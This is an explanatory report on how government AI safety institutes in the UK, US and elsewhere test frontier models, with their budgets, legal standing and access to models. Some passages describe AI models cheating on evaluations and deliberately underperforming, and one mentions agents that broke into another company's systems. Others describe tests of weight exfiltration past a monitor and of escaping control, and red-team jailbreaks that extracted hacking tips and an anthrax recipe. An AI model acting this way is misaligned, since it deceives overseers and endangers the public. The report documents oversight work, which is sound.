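# How government AI safety institutes conduct and validate independent model audits

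## What the institutes are and what they test

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to test them. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also maintains the country's measurement standards. An institute examines a model, often before its release, to find out whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, whether its protections against misuse hold, and whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for. Governments and companies act on the findings, so it matters whether they are correct and whether a second laboratory investigating the same questions would reach the same findings.

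### Origins and names

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Time reported that the British and American governments both announced institutes there to give themselves the technical capacity to judge the most advanced models. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which dated from April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute, while the US AI Safety Institute was new. The US institute's first job, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), was to create guidelines, tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

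The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives two reasons for a state to do this work. Most testing of the strongest models happened inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, that only a state can supply. This second reason seems right, but outsiders cannot easily check a test that relies on secret knowledge.

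Other governments followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network of institutes, and its members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union, and its mission statement called them "technical organisations". Membership was unchanged in July 2026.

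Singapore and Canada each still have a "safety institute", but the two largest institutes and the network have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain was first, on 14 February 2025, when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. That is only partly true, because the founding paper of 2023 listed four areas for early testing, and one of them, "societal impacts", included biased outputs and discrimination. The institute still works on other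 parts of that area, such as how models persuade and manipulate people. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science and technology ministry to which the institute belonged, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned it to the Cabinet Office.

The American change was sharper in tone. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security measures. The department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. Testing continued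 after the change. NIST lists work under both names, which included a joint pre-release test with the British institute under the old name and evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai under the new one.

The American institute changed its name a second time in 2026, after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the phrase more aspirational than descriptive. CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The change seems to be one of vocabulary, since the duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*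 match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. Of the new names, this one has the most bearing on whether a result should be believed. "Measurement" implies a higher standard than "safety" or "security", because people who call something a measurement normally expect that another competent laboratory would get about the same value. The Network has begun to work towards that standard. Its first guide to good practice, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), advises testers on choosing benchmarks, keeping results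 comparable and logging what happens in a test.

### The working vocabulary

An *evaluation* is a defined test of a model that yields a score or a finding. For example, an institute that wants to know whether a new model could help an unskilled attacker break into a company's computers might give the model forty practice break-ins of increasing difficulty and count how many it completes.

In an *audit*, an outside party uses one or more evaluations to examine a model against a stated question and reach a judgement. In the invented case, the judgement might be that the model would save an expert some time on an attack but would not enable a beginner to complete one. The score alone does not establish this. The judgement also depends on an inference from forty practice networks to real ones, which can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

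A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a break-in, it needs software, called a *scaffold*, that runs its commands, returns the output to it and lets it continue through many steps. A poorly designed scaffold can make a model seem less capable than it is.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, settings and computing budget. Without it, a low score could mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers failed to bring out the ability. The British government identified this problem at the outset and called it the "evaluation-capability gap". The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes a line of research to ensure that the systems under test perform at the limit of current technology. The institute also found that quick automated tests often miss the upper end of a model's hacking ability. It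 therefore adds "expert probing", in which teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly to find out how much they can get it to do and how little human help it needs.

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse. Testers often ask the developer to switch them off for some tests, because if the model refuses to attack the forty practice networks, the institute can't measure how well it could attack them.

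A *transcript* is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. It can show details that the score leaves out, such as how the model succeeded. A model that completes 22 break-ins may have found 22 weaknesses, or it may have found a file of passwords that a tester accidentally left on the machine.

*Validation* means showing that a test measures what its makers say it measures and that people can rely on its result. For the forty break-ins, this would include checking that the practice networks resemble real ones and that the tasks labelled hard are hard for people. These checks tend to lag behind the tests. When UK AISI wrote its research agenda, it had already built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations but still listed comparing their difficulty with human performance as future work.

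*Repeatability* is agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is agreement when a different laboratory performs the test with its own staff and equipment. Suppose the institute gets 22 out of 40, then runs everything again a week later with the same people, scaffold and settings, and gets 23. Its repeatability is good. If an institute in another country takes the same model and a written description of the test, builds its own scaffold, and gets 13, reproducibility is poor even though nobody has miscounted. Perhaps the second scaffold cut the model off after fewer steps. Agreement between laboratories makes a result more credible, but it does not replace validation. Even if both institutes had got 22, their scores could still be misleading, for instance because the solutions to half the tasks were on the internet when the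 model was trained.

### Capability, safeguards and propensity

The institutes mostly test what a model can do, how well its safeguards block misuse, and what it tends to do without being asked.

Capability tests are the most developed. The AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's own computers. Two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap matters to governments because an open-weight model can't be recalled after release, so it gives a rough idea of how long defenders have before a new skill is available to everyone. A comparison like this is also somewhat more reliable than a single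 score, because tasks that are too easy are too easy for every model, and part of the error cancels out. Errors from poor elicitation would not cancel in the same way if the testers knew how to get the best performance from one group of models but not the other.

UK AISI's research agenda describes a safeguards test of whether models help with crime. The institute worked with other parts of government to write a set of requests for technical assistance. Some were openly harmful, such as a request for ways to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The testers greatly expanded the set by rewording and repeating the requests, then gave them to a range of models. Another language model graded each reply as substantial help, unsubstantial help or refusal. A high share of substantial replies points to weak refusal training.

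The institute acknowledges that the test used only text, gave the model a single request with no follow-up, and measured whether the model complied rather than whether its help would have been useful to a criminal. The single request is probably the most serious of these limits, because a determined user who is refused will try again in other words. A good result therefore shows that a model refuses casual requests, but not how well it would resist a persistent attacker.

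Propensity is the hardest of the three to assess. UK AISI's research agenda includes exploring how inclined models are to take severely harmful actions of their own accord, such as trying to escape human control permanently. But much of the testing related to this aim still measures capability. For example, the institute built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. One tests whether a model can smuggle out another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model catching it. A test of propensity would assign only the legitimate job and check whether the model smuggled out the weights anyway.

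The American centre's research blog post "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations" discusses cheating, a more mundane tendency that is easier to observe. An agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, cheats when it gets its score in a way the test was meant to rule out, such as by looking up a published solution. It can do this without being prompted to. Cheating is worth studying as a propensity, and it also undermines capability tests because the score no longer reflects the skill being tested.

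Testers can show that a model is able to do something with one clean success, but they cannot quite rule out an ability, however many times the model fails. Similarly, safeguards that nobody has yet broken may still be breakable, and a model may still behave badly in ways that nobody has yet seen. The British government acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might neither find the limits of a model's capabilities nor give assurance that safeguards work. Reassuring findings therefore need more support than alarming ones, and much of that support has to come from showing how hard the testers tried to find problems.

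### What an audit is not

An institute's audit does not license a model for release. The founding paper states that UK AISI is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares AI testing with car testing. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI audits have no such standard. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October 2026 not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but this was an appeal rather than an order.

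It is not a certificate either. Some people want certification to develop around the institutes, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the national accreditation service certify private testing firms rather than models, with UK AISI helping to set the requirements.

The institutes' audits mainly examine models. They do not check a company's accounts or assess whether its managers follow their own procedures or listen to their safety staff, so a model could do well in every test even if the company behind it were badly run. The founding paper does include the adequacy of cybersecurity measures among the things to evaluate, which comes closer to examining the company itself.

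The EU's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and CAISI works through what NIST describes as voluntary agreements.

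## Legal status, budgets and staff

Governments created most of the institutes without passing a law, so a later government could close them just as easily. Of the institutes compared here, only the EU's AI Office has legal power over developers. The British institute's annual budget is about eight times that of the American one, although most of the leading developers are American.

### Nine institutes compared

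The British and American entries in the table draw on press reports and government announcements from 2026. The rest mostly reflect what each government announced when it set up its institute, so some details will have changed. Comparable figures for the smaller institutes are scarce, and a dash marks each missing figure.

| Institute | Host body | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
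| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Government decision | £360 million in total backing (May 2026), plus £120 million (October 2026) | Over 100 technical experts (October 2026) | None; relies on goodwill |
| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Government decision; a House bill would put it into law | Up to $10 million a year | — | None; voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of 2024, with powers from the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | Over 125 in 2025, across all its work | Can demand information and access, and fine companies |
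| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | — | — | None |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | — | — | None; the science ministry enforces the act |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government decision | S$50 million for the host research centre | — | None |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | — | None |
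| France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision; not a separate legal body | — | Staff of its member bodies | None |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | A$29.9 million | — | None |

The budgets are not directly comparable. Canada's averages C$10 million a year, somewhat less than the American centre's. Singapore's S$50 million went to a research centre that does other work besides AI testing.

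Singapore's and South Korea's institutes are part of research organisations, so they have easy access to researchers but probably less contact with the security services than a body inside central government has. France's institute coordinates existing organisations and did not require a new one. They include the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute and the national metrology laboratory.

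India and China have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but neither country belongs to the Network. Both institutes are more like alliances of existing research bodies than single laboratories, so it is hard to give a budget or headcount for either.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is not a legal entity separate from its ministry, which made it easy to move when the prime minister broke up the science ministry in July 2026. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, objected that the ministry had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation, and that moving responsibilities again would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus. It was writing about the ministry as a whole, and a research group with its own staff and mission may suffer less. Four months later, the footer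 of UK AISI's website still placed it in the old ministry, though the footer may have been out of date.

The New York Times put the government's backing for the institute at £360 million, or about $480 million. This must be a total for several years, because ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The British budget would then be roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year.

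HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but gave no time period. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a single £500 million sum for "testing frontier AI", cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The £120 million is probably part of that sum.

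In May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Two years earlier it had just over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The May figure is for employees and the October figure is for technical experts, so it is unclear how much the institute grew over the summer.

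Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), which is high for the British civil service but low for the field. The New York Times reported that many of them had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars, and that some called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not plan to stay long. If the people who built a test leave before the next model arrives, their successors may not run quite the same test, because it depends partly on details that only its builders remember, such as why they chose a certain step limit or which tasks tend to crash.

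The institute has tried to widen its pool of recruits. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire there. The head of its red team (the group that attacks models' safeguards) is an American who turned down a technology job in that city. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition for recruits from other public bodies and American nonprofits.

Salaries probably take up a fairly small part of the budget. A hundred people at the pay ceiling would cost £14.5 million a year, about a quarter of the £60 million estimated above. Some of the rest funds outside researchers. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants from a programme that offered up to £200,000 each. Some presumably goes on computing. The institute lists "substantial" computing resources among its advantages, and in its first months it helped set up the country's fastest supercomputer. An institute with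 its own machines can run open-weight models without anyone's permission and without the developer watching, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release.

The institute's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. Henry de Zoete was director by early September, and at the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell, according to the signatures on their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer since 2024, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), so the institute kept some access to her knowledge of how it built its research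 programme.

### The American centre

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the centre paid everyone the British salary ceiling of $195,000, the full $10 million would cover 51 salaries and leave almost nothing for computing or outside experts.

The American government can bring more to a test than the centre's budget pays for. In November 2024 the centre, then the US AI Safety Institute, formed a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. The energy department's laboratories employ nuclear weapons experts, but those experts have other work, and the centre does not control how they spend their time.

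Its leadership was less stable than the British institute's. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Burns had lasted four days in the job, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Fall while Burns was still being onboarded.

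Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that Fall had resigned in July, three months after his appointment. The department gave CyberScoop no details about why he left and named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as acting head. Raman still held both posts in November. Testing can probably continue for a while under a part-time head, but hiring and negotiations with companies are harder to sustain. By November staff had also left, and Reuters had relayed a report that the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. That would be a serious loss of experience for such a small organisation, and it might also weaken the centre's independence.

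A House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the centre in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That figure is a limit, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. At the British pay ceiling, $20 million would cover about 100 salaries, roughly UK AISI's headcount, and leave nothing for computing.

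Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and withdrew that amendment for a similar reason. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher budget and promised to settle the figure later.

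After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In November the centre was still receiving $10 million a year. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader AI bill that includes the same step. But their draft would override many state AI laws, which is likely to be far more contentious than the centre.

### What money and skills decide

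An institute's budget most directly affects how many models it can examine. If a thorough audit occupies ten people for a month, an institute with fifty testers can run five audits at once, and one with twenty can run two. If four companies release new models in the same month, the smaller institute has to skip two or give each model half the effort. Halving the effort is the more dangerous choice if the published result does not mention it, because readers will assume that a model with no reported problems was fully examined.

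Staff time, expertise and computing can affect what a safeguard test finds. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the British red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A team with only four hours might have concluded that the safeguards held. In another session, a chatbot at first refused to give four experts instructions for making anthrax. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The attack required people who could design it and enough computing to run it.

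A computer scientist can see that a chatbot has stopped refusing dangerous requests, but an AI safety institute needs a microbiologist to judge whether the chatbot's recipe for anthrax would work. For some weapons, the institute needs someone with a security clearance, because the details that separate a working method from a failed one are secret. Writing test questions about those weapons also requires clearance, since a question about the hardest step reveals which step is hardest. An institute without cleared experts can still test chemistry and biology with published material, but the test may measure textbook knowledge more than the ability to help with a weapon.

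UK AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies and works with them on emerging threats, which gives it an advantage over an institute in a university. Institutes without such links will probably do better in fields where the expertise is open, such as testing models in their own national languages. Dividing the work this way would save money, but very few laboratories would be able to check some of the most alarming findings.

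Cyber tests need less secrecy but a lot of labour. One of the British institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Staff have to build and maintain that network. Measuring the human time properly with ten experts would take 200 hours for this one task, and an institute with dozens of tasks can't do this for all of them. Institutes with small budgets therefore tend to cut validation before testing, because a score looks complete without a human comparison.

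Funding also helps an institute work quickly. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the company withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. An institute could hardly work that fast without tests already built and staff free to run them. Publishing so soon can influence how defenders respond, but it leaves little time to repeat a surprising result.

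Shared tools reduce everyone's costs. Several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations, as do independent evaluators in the US and elsewhere. A new institute with ten engineers does not have to spend its first year writing its own. But a fault in the shared software could produce the same wrong score in several countries.

Extra money does not necessarily lead to more testing, because a grant of £120 million cannot quickly double the number of people who know how to test a frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff UK AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for example by making the institute a research funder. The government has since given the institute more duties. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and the prime minister has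 offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries. The staff who test models would presumably do much of this work too.

### Statute or administrative body

A law could give an institute a secure existence, a duty to account for its work, and powers over companies. UK AISI and CAISSI have none of these, and both had problems in 2026 that a law might have eased.

An institute has little security if a minister can move or rename it at will. It has difficulty promising recruits a career, or promising a company that the people who receive its secrets will still be there next year. It may also struggle to keep a test unchanged long enough to compare models over several years. A statute would not solve all of this. The president can dismiss the heads of many agencies that Congress created, even some with fixed terms, so a law could have protected Burns only if it had limited the grounds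 for dismissing the director. The House bill also does not guarantee the centre's funding.

Accountability is a less familiar argument for a statute. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had been waiting almost two months for confirmation of a meeting with the institute. A busy summer and a change of ministry may explain the delay, but a statute could require the institute to tell Parliament each year which models it had and had not tested.

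The institutes' powers over companies are the most contested issue. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked in a letter to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. UK AISI relies on companies' goodwill, which has not been enough for its researchers to learn how companies train their top models.

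Governments can set up administrative bodies quickly. Britain formed its AI taskforce in April 2023, and by February 2024 the institute that grew out of it had begun testing models before release. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. If the British institute had waited for its own law, it would have missed several generations of models.

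Laws also fix details that may soon be wrong. The House bill sets a spending level up to 2032 and caps the number of technical experts. Its sponsor admitted he did not know the right figure for either. The British institute roughly tripled its staff in two years without asking Parliament to change a figure in law.

Companies may also be more open with an institute that cannot punish them. When the British red team finds a weakness, it tells the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. A company that expected a fine might show its testers as little as the law allowed. This argument is plausible but untested. The EU's AI Office, which can fine companies, will provide the first real evidence.

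In his October speech, Narayan said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the country got its first factory inspectors, four of them for thousands of mills. He concluded that laws need institutions with the expertise to act on them. He is right, and the lesson applies to any government that grants powers to an institute without hiring testers. But the example also supports giving institutes legal powers, because an act of Parliament created the inspectors' posts and gave them the right to enter the mills.

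The two approaches can be combined. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 by government decision, and the AI Basic Act later gave it a legal basis but left enforcement to the ministry. A short law of that kind could also limit the grounds for dismissing the director and require an annual report, while leaving staff numbers and the choice of tests to people who can change them quickly. Such a law would do little to improve access to models, the area where the lack of powers is most limiting.

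## How institutes get access to models

A closed model runs only on its developer's computers, so an institute can test it before release only if the developer provides access. The developer may offer anything from the chat service its customers use to the model's weights and training records, and what an auditor can conclude depends heavily on the access given. Institutes now obtain access by voluntary agreement, through a government request that companies may decline, or, in the EU, under a law backed by fines.

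### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four types, three of them named with terms from software testing. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. *White-box* access covers the whole system, including the weights. The paper adds a fourth type, *outside-the-box* access, for information about how the company built and deployed the model.

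An institute that signs up for a chatbot account gets the same black-box access as any customer. It can run test questions and try to talk the model out of its refusals. If the model gives a dangerous answer, the institute has shown that any customer could get one too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts this realism as an advantage of black-box audits, but treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and doesn't specify when an auditor needs more. A refusal is harder to interpret, because many companies put separate filters around a model, and an auditor with only this access cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The product is also already public when an institute tests it this way, so any warning comes late.

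An early copy of a model lets an institute find problems while the developer can still fix them or postpone the release. But the copy may differ from the released product, because companies keep adjusting a model's filters, tools and instructions. Miles Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI companies. They also report that companies sometimes update a model during a test, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, without telling the testers. Auditors with ordinary access have few ways to detect these changes.

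Developers can also supply a version with its safeguards off, often called a "helpful-only" model. Testing it gives a more accurate measure of the model's abilities, but auditors also have to test the protected version to learn how easily a criminal could reach those abilities in the released product. If the safeguards are only partly removed, the model may fail a simulated cyberattack because it is partly refusing, and testers may mistake this for a lack of skill.

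Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide this text from users. An auditor who can read it may be able to tell whether a model did not know the next step of an attack or suspected a test and held back. A written plan to fail the test on purpose is strong evidence that the model held back. Reasoning without such a plan is only weak evidence that it did not, because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models' explanations of their decisions often do not match how they reached them. In the few trials in which companies have shared reasoning text, they have tended to provide a fixed set of examples instead of the text behind every answer, which means the auditor also has to trust whoever picked the examples.

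Auditors can use much stronger methods if they have the weights or can run programs on them. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, so a program can use those calculations, instead of guessing, to find an input that makes the model fail. Attacks found this way often look like gibberish, so human testers would be unlikely to think of them. Auditors can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it a little further, to find out whether it has a dangerous skill that it doesn't normally show. Researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples.

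Auditors with white-box access can also study the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Black-box testers could only collect conversations and look for flattery. If white-box testers found nothing in the model's internal activity that distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, they would have better evidence that it did not pander to them. These methods are imperfect, however, and the weights do not show what text the model was trained on.

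An auditor can use training records to check whether the answers to a test were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill. The company's own test results also help, because the auditor can concentrate on what the company did not check. But an auditor who relies on records can't easily detect what the company left out. Brundage and colleagues suggest "compute accounting", in which auditors track how a company used its computing power and look for training runs it did not disclose, though they admit this is technically difficult.

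Companies have a legitimate reason to guard their weights, since a leak could expose trade secrets and give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that uses secure hardware to protect both the model and the test, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. On-site work requires no new technology, so security alone probably does not explain why companies share so little. Casper and colleagues point out that, without a legal requirement, developers have strong incentives to limit access.

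Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors must disclose their level of access for readers to interpret their results properly. Brundage and colleagues developed this into four "AI Assurance Levels", which link access and time to the confidence an audit can support. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
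|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, reasoning text, control over filters | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
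| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

A level 1 auditor might test a model for three weeks and report no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is a modest claim, and the auditor has to trust most of what the company says to make it. The proposal makes level 1 the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced frontier systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

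The deepest reported access was in trials by the British and American institutes and two nonprofit evaluators. It consisted of testing through an interface, some reasoning text, helpful-only versions of models, a few internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. This is roughly level 1 access, so even the institutes with the most access could not detect a company that wanted to mislead them.

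### Voluntary agreements

UK AISI obtains closed models through partnerships with their developers. These relationships predate the institute, which, according to The New York Times, grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies get expert testing of their safeguards and a private report of any weaknesses, and the institute gets to examine models it could not otherwise reach. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini, which is some evidence that companies will keep cooperating with an institute that finds fault with them. But the companies still decide which version to send and when, and the institute's researchers do not learn how it was trained.

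The American institute made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover all the leading developers.

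On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's new instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow experts from other agencies to take part and to test in classified settings.

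By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Some were probably much smaller than a level 1 audit, because 40 audits at that level would cost between $12 million and $24 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and the centre receives at most $10 million a year. Smaller evaluations could still be useful for comparing models but would not support a broad judgement about any of them.

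Under a voluntary system, companies can refuse to give access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason. They adapt the idea from financial auditing, where an auditor who cannot obtain the evidence says so in the published opinion or declines to give one. An institute could draw such a conclusion without a new law, although it might lose the company's cooperation on the next model.

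### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Among other things, it told several agencies to create, within 60 days, a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

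The other was a voluntary framework for sharing models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. The public release may come much later. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

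An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony. White House adviser David Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The length of the window seems to be based more on the companies' schedules than on how long a good test takes. Thirty days is enough for a short level 1 audit, but not for a level 2 audit, which takes months.

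Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company that declines to join the programme can still be given the label, based on a secret test that it cannot see or contest. His objection is reasonable, although the NSA would struggle to test a closed model before release if the developer refused to provide it, so the label may come only once the model is on sale. Congressional Research Service analysts saw other possible gaps, including a definition of covered models that is too narrow and a review that is too short to find the risks. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons could fall below the threshold.

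The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News. Without the framework, outsiders cannot know whether developers are supposed to provide a version of the model without safeguards, the model's reasoning text, or only an ordinary interface. If the government later announces that a model passed, outsiders will have little basis for judging how much that means.

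Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. The congressional analysts say the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows the government can do this has a reason to cooperate beforehand, regardless of what the order says about licensing.

### The EU's legal powers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes a package of amendments that postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later. The postponement did not affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

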